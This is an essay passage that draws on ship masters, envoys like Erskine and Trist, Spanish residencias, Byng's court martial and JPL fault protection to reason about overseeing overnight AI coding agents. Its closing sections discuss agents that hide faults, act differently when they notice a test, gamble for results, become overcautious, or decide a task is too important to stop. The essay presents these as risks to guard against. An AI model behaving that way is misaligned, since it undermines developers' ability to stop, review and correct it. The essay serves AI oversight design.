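Courts dealt with this by requiring lenders to investigate. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision on the *Julia Blake* in 1883, it placed the burden of proof on the lenders. They had to look into the facts and judge, at their own risk, whether the absent owner would have done, or ought to have done, what the master was doing. The Bank of St. Thomas had asked only whether the security was worth enough and the paperwork was in order. According to the trial judge, a lender who made reasonable inquiries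 could keep his security even if he had been misinformed.

This meant that the loan was checked in port, before the money changed hands, by someone who would lose if the check was done badly. The Hudson's Bay captains who bought furs from the factors they might have reported had the opposite incentive. But a bank also earns interest by lending, and it may hear only the master's side of the story. The lenders' lawyers objected that such inquiries would make it harder for ships in distress to borrow, but the Privy Council had already answered in *The Hamburg* that commerce would gain from fewer careless or fraudulent loans.

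Lawsuits took years. The last ruling on the *Julia Blake* came almost seven years after the loan, and the one on the *Winson*'s wheat came more than six years after the first barge reached Manila. To avoid judging a master by what people learned later, courts considered how things looked when he acted. Smith wrote of the course that was "apparently" best, and the American judges wrote of what was "apparently proper". This standard is fair to the agent but doesn't prevent the damage. Judging masters afterwards worked tolerably well for ships because most of the losses were in money, which a court can transfer between the parties years later.

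An agent may also gain by not asking, as Knowlton seems to have. The bank's lawyers argued that if he should have contacted the cargo's owners, the bank should lose only its 14% interest, or $1,624, and still recover the loan itself from the rosewood. Under that rule, a lender would have had little reason to insist that a master telegraph the owners. The judges rejected the argument and held the pledge void against the cargo "to any extent", so the bank lost most of its money.

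Knowlton was not a party to the case, never testified, and lost nothing from the judgment. The rule restrains a master like him only if the next lender asks for proof that he has contacted the owners.

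## Diplomats who exceeded their instructions: Erskine in 1809 and Trist in 1847

No court could make up for a bad treaty by moving money between the parties, as it could for a ship master's mistake, so governments kept the final decision for themselves. An envoy could negotiate and sign a treaty, but his government usually had to approve it before it took effect, a step called ratification.

### Full powers, instructions and ratification

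An envoy carried two documents. One, called his full powers, showed the other side that he could negotiate and sign for his government. *Model Instrument of Full Powers*, a modern template, is little more than one sentence in which a head of state, head of government or foreign minister authorises a named person to sign a named treaty. A note at the bottom offers a choice between signing "subject to ratification" and signing without that reservation.

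A diplomat's instructions were for him alone, unless his government let him show them. They set out what he had to obtain, what he could concede and how much he could pay. If his government ratified the treaty, it did so later, in a separate document.

An envoy could therefore have authority to sign a treaty but not to agree to its terms. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim, quoted in an Irish government paper in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, wrote that instructions are "a matter between the envoy and his home State exclusively". He also held that a treaty made against them did not bind the state. The other side could thus lose a treaty because of instructions it had no right to read. Commercial law protects outsiders somewhat better. According to Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, an agent who exceeds his authority does not bind his principal unless he appeared to have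 that authority.

Ratification removes most of the problem, because the other side knows that a diplomat's signature is provisional and can wait for his government to approve the agreement. In 1809 the United States acted on its agreement with Erskine before Britain had approved it.

### Erskine's agreement

In 1807 Britain, at war with Napoleon, issued the Orders in Council, decrees that restricted neutral countries' trade with France. The United States responded with trade bans. By March 1809 American law forbade trade with both Britain and France, but the president could reopen trade with either country if it stopped interfering with American ships.

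On 23 January 1809 George Canning, the British foreign secretary, wrote to David Erskine, the British minister in Washington. He offered to withdraw the orders if the United States would agree to three conditions:

- lift its bans on trade with Britain while keeping those on France;
- give up any wartime trade with enemy colonies that had been closed to it in peacetime;
- recognise Britain's right to seize American ships that tried to trade with France or its allies.

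Canning wanted a formal written commitment to all three and planned to withdraw the orders once it reached London. He also allowed Erskine to show the Americans the whole letter.

The letter arrived on 7 April. Erskine showed it to nobody because he thought its demands would end the talks at once. Instead, he raised the conditions with Robert Smith, the secretary of state. Smith told him that President James Madison would keep the ban on trade with France but could not bind Congress to it. He said the colonial trade belonged in a formal treaty and hardly mattered while Congress banned trade with France. On the third condition, Smith said no president could let a foreign navy enforce American law, though Americans whose ships were seized while breaking it could not claim compensation. Erskine accepted all three answers.

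The two men exchanged short notes on 18 and 19 April. Erskine wrote that he was authorised to declare that the orders would be withdrawn on 10 June, but he had no such authority. Madison immediately issued a proclamation reopening trade with Britain from that date, without having asked to see Erskine's powers or instructions.

Erskine's despatches reached London on 22 May, 33 days after the notes. Canning, his principal, began writing a disavowal within hours and ordered Erskine home on 30 May. The news reached the United States on 21 July, 93 days after the notes. Erskine had allowed only 52 days between the notes and the start of trade, so at the speed of those crossings, London could not have stopped the agreement before it took effect.

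### What London could not take back

Merchants began shipping before 10 June. The French minister in Washington, who was trying to discourage the agreement, complained that 1,200 ships and goods worth 200 million francs had already left American ports. By late July merchants had shipped nearly two years' accumulated produce. Congress had also stopped recruiting for the army and allowed the president to reduce the navy if foreign relations improved.

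Both governments tried to limit the damage. Britain let American ships that had left for Dutch ports between 19 April and 20 July finish their voyages. The US Treasury told customs officers not to penalise ships that came because of the agreement. In his proclamation of August 1809, *Renewal of Trade*, Madison recounted how he had relied on Erskine's declaration. He brought back the ban on British trade, although Congress had not expressly given him the power to do so.

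However, the goods had already been shipped. Albert Gallatin, the treasury secretary, wrote on 27 July that American property was now all at sea and that Britain could easily stand two years without American trade. The merchants may have profited from those three months, but their government had given up its main means of pressuring Britain in return for a promise that Erskine had no power to make.

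Erskine argued that he had served Canning's aims and departed only from the form of his instructions. He had a point, since Canning later admitted that the third condition could hardly have gone into an agreement and that he would have been satisfied if the Americans had refused it. But Erskine could have written home to ask. Canning had drafted his instructions to Erskine before Congress passed its new trade law. Nothing in Washington had to be settled that April, and a ship's master with that much time would have had to wait for an answer.

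Some British politicians thought Britain had to disavow Erskine's agreement completely. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports a speaker in February 1810 who argued that nothing less would keep good faith between the two nations, and who treated the wisdom of Canning's instructions as a separate question. It is hard to see how a disavowal kept faith with the Americans who had already sailed. Canning made a better argument, that the Americans had left no room for compromise by publishing the notes so quickly. Madison could have kept the notes private and his ports closed for three months, and a British refusal would then have done him very little harm.

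The developer of the online shop has the same protection when she reviews her agent's proposed changes in the morning, as long as nothing else has used them first. If another program built on a change at 2 a.m., she can still reject the change, but she will also have to repair what that program built.

### Trist's instructions

The United States went to war with Mexico in May 1846. In April 1847 President James K. Polk sent Nicholas Trist, the chief clerk of the State Department, to travel with the army and make peace when he could. The editorial notes in *Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo*, a documentary edition of the treaty, describe his discretion as wide. He had to obtain New Mexico and Upper California, for which he could pay up to $20 million. He could go to $25 million if Mexico added either Lower California or a right of transit across the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, and to $30 million if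 it added both. He could change most of the other terms if he needed to, but he was not to pay any money until Mexico ratified the treaty.

The War Department gave much worse orders to General Winfield Scott, who commanded the army. It told him to stop fighting if Trist notified him that a certain "contingency" had occurred, but didn't say what the contingency was. It was Mexico's ratification of a signed treaty, which Scott could have learned from Trist's instructions. Washington had allowed Trist to share these but hadn't told him to, and for about two weeks he didn't. Scott concluded that Trist, a clerk, could halt his army whenever he liked, and objected furiously. By the second week of June, the two men were still not speaking, and Washington had seen only part of their correspondence.

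Scott and Trist later became friends and together kept some things from Washington. In July Scott, with Trist's encouragement, paid $10,000 towards a scheme to bribe Mexican officials into making peace. Polk and his cabinet didn't know about it until 11 December.

### The recall and the treaty

Peace talks during a short armistice failed, and Scott took Mexico City in September. Polk recalled Trist in October. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nicholas Philip Trist*, Polk feared that Trist's presence would make the Mexicans think the United States was eager enough for peace to accept poor terms. Scott could forward any offer Mexico wanted to make.

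The letter reached Trist on 16 November. Mexico's congress elected a new interim president that month, which Polk could not have known when he wrote. Trist believed the chance of peace might be lost if he went home, and on 3 December he told the Mexican leaders he was ready to negotiate. They knew about the recall and negotiated with him anyway. On 2 February 1848 he signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo, under which Mexico gave up New Mexico and Upper California for $15 million. His old instructions had allowed him to offer up to $20 million.

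The treaty reached Washington on 19 February. Polk wrote in his diary that Trist had "acted very badly", but that this was no reason to reject an acceptable treaty. Two days later he told his cabinet he would send it to the Senate. If he were starting again he would demand more territory, but he doubted Mexico would ever agree to it. His opponents controlled the House of Representatives, and he expected them to refuse him men and money if he turned down terms he had authorised the previous April. The army in Mexico would then waste away, and he might lose New Mexico and California.

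In his *Special Message* to the Senate on 29 February, Polk condemned Trist's disobedience but recommended the treaty. He also argued that his government could have disavowed everything Trist did after the recall, but that Mexico was bound because its commissioners had known about the recall. This argument was convenient for Polk because it left only his government free to back out. Nobody had to test it, because Mexico ratified the treaty in May.

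Four of the five members of the Senate's foreign relations committee first wanted to reject the treaty because Trist had lacked authority, and to send a new commission to Mexico. Polk replied that it would be "worse than an idle ceremony" to negotiate the same treaty twice. The Senate approved it on 10 March by 38 votes to 14, and it would have failed if four supporters had voted against it. The senators removed Article 10, which dealt with old land grants in Texas and elsewhere, and which Trist had added without instructions. But they accepted his much larger overreach, which was to negotiate the treaty without authority.

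It could do this because very little had happened in the meantime. Erskine's agreement took effect on a fixed date, whether or not London had approved it. Under Trist's treaty, by contrast, the two sides were to arrange a pause in the fighting as soon as he signed, but either could have resumed fighting. The American army did not have to leave, and the United States did not have to pay, until the governments had ratified the treaty. The Senate tightened these terms by requiring the governments to exchange ratifications before the withdrawal began.

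Even so, Polk was not as free as he claimed to be. Before Trist signed the treaty on 2 February, Polk could have held out for more land without publicly refusing anything. Afterwards, he had to either accept the treaty or explain to a hostile Congress why he was rejecting his own terms. An agent who lacks the authority to bind his principal can still make it very hard for the principal to reject what the agent has agreed to.

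### Was Trist right to disobey?

Trist's best argument for ignoring his recall is that he knew more than Polk did. Polk's decision rested on news from September, when talks had just failed, but by December the Mexican government was willing to negotiate. Polk could still reject the treaty if Trist was wrong to stay, but no later order from Washington could bring back the opportunity if Trist left and it passed. Trist also kept to the main limits in his April instructions and did not deceive the Mexicans about his position.

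Trist could probably have asked Washington and had an answer before he signed, but only by sending a special messenger. The messenger who carried the treaty to Washington took 17 days. At that speed, a question sent on 16 November would have arrived on 3 December. Even if the reply had taken 46 days, the longest the recall could have taken, Trist would have had it by 18 January, two weeks before he signed. Ordinary letters could be far slower. One that he wrote on 29 December had still not reached the Senate's files when Polk submitted the treaty eight weeks later.

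The law was against him. The US Supreme Court had already heard a case about an agent accused of departing from his orders, which involved three cargoes of tobacco captured on their way to Spain. According to the report of the case, an agent must follow his principal's orders and answer for any harm if he doesn't, "however fair may have been his motives".

Such a strict rule makes sense because every order sent over a long distance is based on old information by the time it arrives, and if that excused disobedience, a principal could never recall a distant agent who wanted to stay. The agent would also be judging his own case, and Trist had every reason to think his mission was worth finishing.

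An agent who is recalled may learn that the principal's aims have changed, as well as his view of the facts. By the time Polk recalled Trist, he wanted more territory than he had wanted in April. He also meant the recall to persuade Mexico that no better offer was coming, which could work only if Trist left. Trist, who was still pursuing the April goals, knew more about Mexican politics than Polk did, but this did not make him a better judge of what Polk wanted.

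The case against disobedience is stronger as a general rule, even though Trist's disobedience helped to end a war. Trist could have told the Mexicans that he had no power to sign, taken down their offer and sent it to Washington by the fastest messenger. Polk could then have considered much the same terms without the pressure of a signed treaty. The Mexicans might have refused to make an offer on that basis, a risk Trist was unwilling to take.

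Erskine's recall came too late, after trade had reopened. Trist's arrived 78 days before he signed the treaty, but he ignored it. The secretary of war also wrote to one of the generals in Mexico about Trist's continued presence at army headquarters, but this did not stop him either. Polk had cancelled Trist's authority, but Trist could still meet the Mexican commissioners, so the order depended on his willingness to obey it. A stop order for an AI agent can avoid this weakness if separate software cuts off the agent's access.

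## Trials after service: Spanish colonial officials and British naval captains

A government that cannot stop a distant official in time can still make him answer for his conduct when he returns or finishes his term. Spain did this with nearly every senior official in its colonies, whether or not anyone had accused him. Britain's Royal Navy did it mainly with captains who had lost a ship or disappointed an admiral in battle.

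### A trial for every official

Spaniards called their trial the *residencia*, because an official who had finished his term had to stay in residence until it was over. Viceroys, district governors and the judges of the regional high courts (*audiencias*) all faced one. The crown appointed a special judge, often from an audiencia. A district governor's judge was often his successor.

The judge posted notices saying where and when he would hear complaints. He also questioned witnesses in private from a prepared list of questions, which gave people who feared the official a chance to speak. Then he put the charges to the official, heard the defence and passed sentence. Lozano Serna's *El Juicio de Residencia Virreinal como medio de control político* follows an eighteenth-century viceroy's trial through these stages to the final bill for costs. After the trial, the papers went to the local audiencia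 or, for senior officials, to the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies from Spain.

The judge could fine a guilty official, ban him from office and, in bad cases, imprison or exile him. Because the fine might be more than the official had left, the crown made him find guarantors before he took office who promised to pay whatever he couldn't. They had money at stake from his first day, which ought to have made them watchful. But in eighteenth-century Mexico the guarantors were often merchants who financed a governor's private trade in his district, so they had as much reason to hide it as he did.

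The crown could also order a *visita*, an inspection during an official's term. The inspector might look into a single court or a whole province, and he could act on his findings while the officials were still in office. An official knew roughly when his residencia would come, so he could tidy his accounts and make peace with his enemies first. A visita was harder to prepare for, but it was slow and expensive. José de Gálvez's inspection of New Spain, which covered what is now Mexico, lasted from 1765 to 1771.

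### Obeying without complying

When an order made no sense by the time it arrived, a Spanish official would declare "I obey but do not comply". This meant that he accepted the king's right to give the order but was suspending it and writing home to explain. Castilian law allowed this if somebody had misinformed the king or if the order would do serious harm. It was a form of escalation, in which an agent stops and refers a decision to the principal.

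Spain's New Laws of 1542 banned colonists from leaving their *encomiendas* (grants of Indigenous people's labour and tribute) to their heirs. In New Spain, the inspector sent to enforce the laws agreed with the viceroy to suspend the most hated ones while the colonists appealed to the king. The king withdrew the ban on inheritance in 1545. In Peru, the viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, insisted on enforcing the laws. The colonists rebelled and killed him in battle in January 1546.

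Suspending the order probably prevented a war in New Spain, and it left the decision with the king. Trist, by contrast, disobeyed by going ahead. But waiting favored the colonists, who got much of what they wanted while the people the laws were meant to protect went on working for them during the appeal. An AI agent that stops because its orders don't fit the situation should tell its principal whom the delay will harm and how.

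### How well the residencia worked

The Marquis of Montesclaros, who governed Peru in the early seventeenth century, compared residencias to the little whirlwinds in city streets that only stir up dust and rubbish. Many historians are nearly as harsh. *Preguntando corruptelas a testigos* (Jiménez Jiménez, 2019) examines the questions put to witnesses about the judges of the Lima audiencia in the last third of the seventeenth century. It concludes that residencias had begun to fail against these judges after mid-century. Experienced judges paid little attention to the laws on their conduct and met few obstacles.

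The Spanish trials were unreliable partly because of who judged them. A new governor who tried his predecessor would face the same trial himself in a few years, so he had good reason to be lenient. He could also take a bribe, or use the trial to ruin a rival. Sebastián Hurtado de Corcuera governed the Philippines until 1644, when his successor had him imprisoned. The crown had him released after about five years and later made him governor of the Canary Islands. If the crown was right to trust him again, the review did more harm than it prevented.

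The standard was also vague. *Empire of Justice* (Rosenmüller, 2019) reports that theologians, lawyers and ordinary people in the Spanish empire argued about what corruption was, and that the limits on gifts were somewhat flexible. A judge and a defendant could honestly disagree about whether a present was a bribe.

Even so, complaints raised in sixteenth-century residencias often led the crown to write new laws. A review can be useful even if it deters nobody, because the principal learns what to forbid next time.

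### How the navy kept track of its captains

A naval captain alone at sea could meet an enemy, choose not to fight and then blame the wind, and nobody in London could say what the wind had been.

The government gave captains a reason to fight by letting crews keep what they captured. The *Naval Prize Act 1743* records that the king granted officers and men sole ownership of the ships and goods they took. For most of the century a captain received three-eighths of a prize's value, and passed one of those eighths to his admiral if he was sailing under an admiral's orders. A merchant ship worth £8,000 brought him £3,000, or £2,000 after an admiral's share. Merchant ships were also much safer to attack than warships, so prize money could tempt a captain away from the merchants he was supposed to be protecting.

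Parliament dealt with that temptation and many others in the Articles of War, the navy's disciplinary code. pdavis.nl's *Legislation on naval discipline* reproduces the 1749 version. An officer who abandoned the convoy he was escorting had to compensate the merchants, and a court could also sentence him to death. A captain who carried goods for private trade lost his career, a much stricter rule than the East India Company's. Some articles protected records. Anyone who failed to hand over a captured ship's papers lost his share of the prize, and anyone who signed a false crew list could never serve again.

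The navy's fighting instructions set rules for captains when fleets met. The most important rule was to keep their places in the line of battle, a single file in which every ship could fire its broadside. Captains, lieutenants and masters (the officers who navigated) each kept a log, so officials at home could compare several accounts of the same day. The fur company's directors could seldom check a factor's journal this way.

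A captain who lost his ship for any reason automatically faced a court martial, a trial by other naval officers, according to the Joseph Bucklin Society. Losing the ship did not by itself make him guilty. Royal Museums Greenwich's *In-letters and orders received by the Navy Board* describes how several much stronger French warships captured the *Falcon* in the West Indies in 1694. The court found that nobody could have saved her and acquitted her captain. Another record at Royal Museums Greenwich concerns the *Portsmouth*, which had lost both topmasts and was outnumbered four to one. Her captain, officers and crew lost all their pay for their time aboard because they had surrendered before the enemy tried to board.

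The verdict on a captain needs to be separate from the loss of his ship. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 captains are careful and have a 2% chance of losing their ship in a year, while the other 100 are careless and have a 6% chance. The careful captains would lose 18 ships and the careless ones 6. If the navy punished everyone who lost a ship, three-quarters of the captains it punished would be careful. If it tried only captains who lost ships, it would miss the 94 careless ones who kept theirs that year. A residencia would have examined those 94, but it would also have spent most of its time on captains who had done nothing wrong.

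### Admiral Byng

In 1756 the government sent Admiral John Byng to stop the French from taking the British fort on Minorca. He had ten leaking ships and too few men, according to The Gazette's *This month in history*. On 20 May he fought a French fleet of about the same size. His leading ships suffered heavy damage, while others, including his own, never came within effective range, according to HistoryNet. Byng consulted his senior captains and sailed back to Gibraltar for repairs and more men. The fort surrendered a few weeks later.

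The navy tried him under Article 12, which applied to anyone who failed to do his utmost in battle through "Cowardice, Negligence or Disaffection". The only penalty was death. Courts could choose a lesser punishment for disobeying orders in battle or for running a ship aground, but Parliament had removed that choice from Article 12.

Tobias Smollett's near-contemporary account, in Scriptorium's *Trial of Admiral Byng*, describes a court horrified by its own verdict. The court found that Byng had not done his utmost to destroy the French ships or relieve the fort. But officers who had stood near him testified that he gave his orders coolly, and the court ruled out cowardice and disaffection. Its members begged the Admiralty, the board that ran the navy, to seek mercy from the king, because the article under which they had convicted him made no allowance for "an error in judgment". The Admiralty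 pointed out that the court had never mentioned negligence, the only remaining ground for the conviction. Twelve senior judges still held that the sentence was legal, and a firing squad shot Byng on 14 March 1757.

The crowds who wanted Byng dead blamed him for losing Minorca. The court applied a better test by judging whether he had done his duty with the ships he had, but Article 12 then gave an honest mistake the same penalty as cowardice. The ministers who had sent him out with a weak fleet were not on trial, and the government had removed passages that helped his case before publishing his report of the battle. A principal who may share the blame for a failure is poorly placed to judge how much of it was the agent's fault.

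Byng had also learned the wrong thing from an earlier trial. Admiral Thomas Mathews left the line to attack the enemy off Toulon in 1744. A court condemned him for breaking the line, and seven captains were condemned for not following him, according to an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute (1929). Byng had been one of Mathews's judges. When his flag captain urged him to close with the French faster at Minorca, Byng refused to get ahead of the other ships and mentioned what had happened to Mathews.

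The essay lists other strange verdicts. Two captains lost command of their ships for pulling out of a battle in 1704 after running out of ammunition, and in 1743 a court dismissed a captain whose ship had drifted away in a calm after enemy fire cut its cables. The essay also lists at least seven acquittals, several of them for captains with damaged ships, so the courts sometimes recognised bad luck.

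The U.S. Naval Institute essay credits Horatio Nelson with ending this habit of trials. Nelson talked through his plans with his captains over breakfast, so they knew what he wanted and he needed few signals once the fighting began. But Nelson had benefited from being judged by results. At the Battle of St Vincent in 1797 he left the line without orders, much as Mathews had, and received a knighthood because the move worked. A young captain comparing the two cases might reasonably have concluded that he could disobey orders as long as he won.

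### Did the rules make captains fight?

The economist Douglas Allen argued in *The British Navy Rules* (2002) that the navy's odd rules worked as a way to monitor captains whom nobody could watch. In a line of battle, a ship that hung back left a gap that the whole fleet could see. The British preferred to attack from upwind, where a damaged ship would drift towards the enemy, whereas a captain on the downwind side could drift to safety and call it bad luck. Lieutenants won promotion mainly through battle, so they had little reason to cover for a timid captain. The navy also had more captains than ships and kept the rest ashore on half pay, so a captain who lost his command was easy to replace and lost his chance of prize money.

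Allen also points out that the navy gave up many of the old rules after ships got steam engines and captains could no longer blame the wind. This fits his theory, but those decades also brought a long peace and a general reform of British government, which may explain much of the change.

Benjamin and Thornberg's *Comment* (2003) replied to Allen, and Benjamin's later work gives more weight to experience and money. Benjamin and Tifrea's *Learning by Dying* (2007) found that the rate at which British captains died in combat fell by 98% between 1660 and 1815, while the navy won more often. It attributes both trends to what commanders learned from long wars and to exceptionally large financial rewards for success. The falling death rate counts against the view that fear of a court martial was the main cause, because captains who fought only because they were afraid to hold back should have died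 more often, unless they were also getting much better at fighting. But the two explanations are compatible, since fear of a court martial could have pushed captains into the battles that taught them how to win.

In *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, Farrell (2005) criticised Allen for treating the navy's rules as an efficient solution to its monitoring problems. A rule can last for a century because it suits powerful people, or because nobody gets round to changing it. Britain also had the largest fleet in Europe for most of this time, so its victories are weak evidence that its rules worked.

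The evidence on punishment itself is better. Voth and Xu (2020), in *Encouraging Others*, found that men related to Byng performed markedly better after his execution. Using records of 963 courts martial, they found a similar improvement among captains related to other convicted officers. Officers who still had other important connections improved little. The improvement seems to have come from losing a protector, after which a man had to earn his next promotion by fighting well.

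Patronage could also help the navy. In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu studied more than 5,800 officers promoted between 1690 and 1849 and found that those with family ties to the top of the navy outperformed those without, although admirals varied a lot in how well they chose. Some evidently knew which of their relatives would make good officers.

### What late review can do for AI agents

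A later review can improve an agent's conduct only if the reviewer has a reliable record and can tell bad luck from bad judgement. The agent must also expect a penalty and care about avoiding it. Lima's judges had little to fear from review, but a naval captain without powerful friends had a great deal to fear, even if the court that tried him might misread what had happened.

The shop's developer can have an excellent record of what her AI agent did overnight if separate software keeps a tamper-proof log of the agent's commands. The agent's own explanation of why it ran a command is less reliable, and she should treat it roughly as the Admiralty treated a captain's remarks about the wind.

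It is much more doubtful that a penalty would deter an AI agent. The agent has no wages, rank or patron to lose, and unless somebody stores notes for it, it starts the next night with no memory of the last review. Developers might train a model to behave as though its work will be reviewed. But its behavior would then depend on the training rather than the penalty, and they would still need to find out how the model behaves when there are signs that nobody will check.

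AI developers have a big advantage in telling luck from judgement because they can rerun the same situation, whereas no court could rerun the battle of Minorca. Suppose an agent deletes a table of customer records. The developer can place the agent in a copy of the system, with the same instructions, a hundred times. Two deletions would indicate a rare slip, though perhaps still an unacceptable one, while sixty would indicate a habit. The method depends on the copy being close enough to the original, and on the agent not behaving differently because it notices that it is in a test.

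She can also choose which nights to examine. Reviewing only the nights with accidents would miss careless work that happened to turn out well, like that of the 94 captains who kept their ships. Adding a random sample of nights without accidents would catch some of it, and reading a log takes far less work than conducting a residencia.

Retraining does not require the agent to fear anything. It can also change every copy of a model in use, whereas dismissing a captain changed the command of only one ship. This makes a wrong lesson more dangerous too. If developers reward a model only for results, they may teach it to gamble, as Nelson's knighthood might have taught a young captain. If they penalise only the faults they find, they may teach it to hide its faults. If they train it hard on a single failure, it may become too cautious next time, as Byng did after judging Mathews.

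Changing the agent's permissions is quicker and easier to reverse. A developer who finds that her agent has altered the payment code may need days to work out why, but she can remove its access to that code right away.

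## What a deep-space probe may do before engineers reply

Engineers have to decide in advance what a spacecraft may do when something breaks and they can't send instructions in time. Court-martialing one captain could make others more careful, but that deterrent doesn't work on a spacecraft's software, and nobody can bring a distant craft home to examine it.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs Voyager 2, which was 11.5 billion miles from Earth in January 2020. A command took about 17 hours to arrive and the reply took another 17, according to *Voyager 2 Returns to Normal Operations* (NASA JPL, 2020). JPL also flew Cassini around Saturn, where the round trip took about three hours. Even that was too long for engineers to respond to some faults. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes one in which a valve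 fails to close while Cassini is repressurising its fuel tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first measurement reached Earth.

Engineers guard against such failures with fault protection, a combination of hardware, software and ground procedures that detects and responds to faults. NASA JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) sets out the rules and lists Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini as missions that used the practice.

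### The two-week rule

Under these rules, the craft handles a fault by itself only if engineers on Earth could not practicably handle it, or if it needs action within two weeks of being detected. For example, the craft switches equipment off at once if a short circuit is draining its power, but if a part is wearing out over several months, it carries on while the engineers decide what to do. Even when the craft acts first, the engineers diagnose the fault and return the craft to normal work.

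A ship's master had to consult the cargo's owners when their answer could arrive before he had to decide. Under JPL's rule, engineers make a similar comparison in advance for each type of fault. The craft then follows a response they have already written, so it has no chance to exaggerate an emergency, as the master of the *Julia Blake* could. Remote Agent, an experimental NASA program, instead worked out its own steps from goals.

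Two weeks is more than a hundred times as long as a signal took to reach Cassini and return. Most of that time is for people to notice the fault, understand it, and get time on one of a few very large antennas. Two weeks is rather short compared with Voyager 2's recovery from a fault in 2010. After a single bit flipped in one of the craft's computers, the team took about two weeks to get engineering data back, another two to get science data, and four and a half months more to correct the craft's timing (Matsumoto, 2016, *Voyager Interstellar Mission*).

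After a fault, the craft puts itself into a safe state, in which it can wait for orders without harm. JPL required the craft to be able to hold this state for at least two weeks. The craft therefore deals with any problem that can't wait two weeks, and the safe state gives engineers time to handle the rest.

### Why receiving orders comes before reporting

To reach a safe state, the craft normally cancels the work it was doing, switches off its science instruments and other inessential equipment, and turns to a position that suits its temperature and its antenna. Sometimes it can't do everything at once. It may not be able to point its antenna at Earth without overheating, for example. JPL set an order of priority for such conflicts:

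1. keep the hardware safe;
2. keep the uplink, which carries commands from Earth;
3. keep the downlink, which carries data back.

Protecting the hardware comes first because a craft with a ruined computer can't receive commands or report back. A craft may go without an uplink for a while if protecting the hardware requires it, but JPL insisted that it must have one in the long term.

The uplink matters more than the downlink because engineers can often repair a spacecraft even when they can't receive its signals. In 1998 a faulty circuit on Voyager 2 issued an unintended command that switched off part of the transmitter. As Matsumoto recounts, the team lost all communication for two and a half days, until a command from Earth switched the part back on. If the receiver had failed instead, the engineers could have received a full description of the problem but couldn't have sent a command to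 fix it.

The same order suits the coding agent that works overnight on the online shop. If the agent stops reporting, the developer can still halt it, as long as the software around it accepts her stop command. If it reports to her every ten minutes but reads no messages until it has finished, she can follow its work but cannot intervene.

### Preventing harm from the response

A protective response can itself do damage. Soon after launch, the Voyagers fired thrusters at the wrong times, and their computers occasionally overrode commands from the ground. The programmers had made the software too sensitive, so it reacted to minor disturbances as if they were major threats (Morrison and Samz, *Voyage to Jupiter*, 1980). Engineers had to rewrite part of the software and transmit the new version.

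JPL's rules allow a response only when a probe is performing unacceptably or when the mission or one of the probe's systems is at significant risk. Where possible, the probe tries mild responses before severe ones, such as resetting a device before permanently replacing it with the spare. Similarly, Claude Code goes back to asking a person after its automatic checks have blocked it repeatedly.

If a faulty sensor could trigger a severe response by mistake, JPL required more than one independent detection at the same time. Severe responses include those that lose the downlink, swap hardware irreversibly, use a lot of fuel, or cancel a critical sequence of commands.

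Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and catches 99% of real faults. If the craft acts only when two independent sensors both report a fault, false alarms fall to about one day in a million, but the craft misses about 2% of real faults instead of 1%. That trade-off makes sense when the response would permanently discard a working radio, but not when it would only switch off a camera for a day. The calculation fails if both sensors depend on the same power supply, since one fault could then make both give false readings.

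False alarms will still happen, so JPL required that a response triggered without a fault not endanger the craft or its mission. An AI developer could apply the same test to an automatic stop. If halting the shop's agent at a random moment could corrupt the customer database, she should fix that before relying on the stop.

JPL also held that if a fault response stops an ordinary sequence of commands, the fault-protection software should not resume it without the ground's involvement. The sequence depends on certain equipment being on and the craft pointing a certain way, and either may have changed. Similarly, if a coding agent stops halfway through a series of database changes, running the remaining steps could make matters worse.

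Voyager's engineers later relaxed this restriction as the delay grew and the team shrank. One of their older routines responded to certain computer errors by stopping everything and waiting. In 1995 they developed a change that would restart some critical functions automatically. Voyager 1 first used it in 2014, and it worked. The engineers also made the craft wait longer before turning itself towards the Sun, by lengthening a timer from 2 days to 30.

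JPL's last safeguard was a record that should let engineers reconstruct the sequence of events without guessing. The craft must keep data from before, during and after a response, timestamp each event, and avoid overwriting the evidence as it recovers. JPL also wanted the craft to report how close each measurement had come to triggering a response. Such near misses are easy to overlook because they trigger no response.

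On 25 January 2020, Voyager 2 was late carrying out a planned roll, which left two high-power systems running at once. The craft overdrew its power supply, so fault protection apparently switched off the science instruments. The software took only this small, reversible step and left the longer job of diagnosis to the engineers. By 28 January they had turned off one of the two systems and turned the instruments back on. They reported on 3 March that everything was back to normal.

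### When finishing comes before safety

A craft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right time to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If fault protection stops the engine, the craft may fly past and never return. JPL therefore made an exception for critical events such as entering orbit, during which completing the event takes priority over keeping the craft safe.

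The reason is easy to see with a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that a fault destroys the craft if it carries on, and let *c* be the share of the mission's value that it loses by stopping. If stopping is otherwise safe, the craft should carry on when

*p* < *c*

During a quiet cruise, stopping might lose 0.1% of the mission's value, so a fault with a 1% chance of destroying the craft is reason enough to stop. On arrival at Saturn, stopping might lose 95% of that value, so the craft should carry on even if the fault has a 30% chance of destroying it.

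The rule that a false alarm must do no harm also becomes a goal instead of a requirement, and engineers may switch off some fault monitors in advance so that a bad reading can't interrupt the event. They can't wait for a fault and then respond, because their order would reach a craft at Saturn about three hours after the fault.

This exception would be dangerous if an agent could invoke it for any task it chose. JPL's engineers chose the critical events themselves, and the exception ended when the event did. A developer could make a similar exception for a database change that is safer to complete than to abandon halfway. She should specify the change before she goes to bed, rather than let the agent decide overnight that its task is too important to stop.

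### What Voyager does when nobody calls

If a spacecraft's receiver breaks, engineers on Earth cannot command the craft to switch to its spare. Voyager therefore has a command-loss timer, a countdown that restarts whenever the craft receives a command. If the countdown reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a fault and tries other receiving equipment.

According to a 1997 Voyager project page, *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition for a 30 Year Extended Mission*, the timer ran for six weeks at the time. When it expired, the craft would try combinations of its redundant receiving hardware and keep the first one that brought in a command. If none did, it would repeat the whole procedure, running it up to four times in all.

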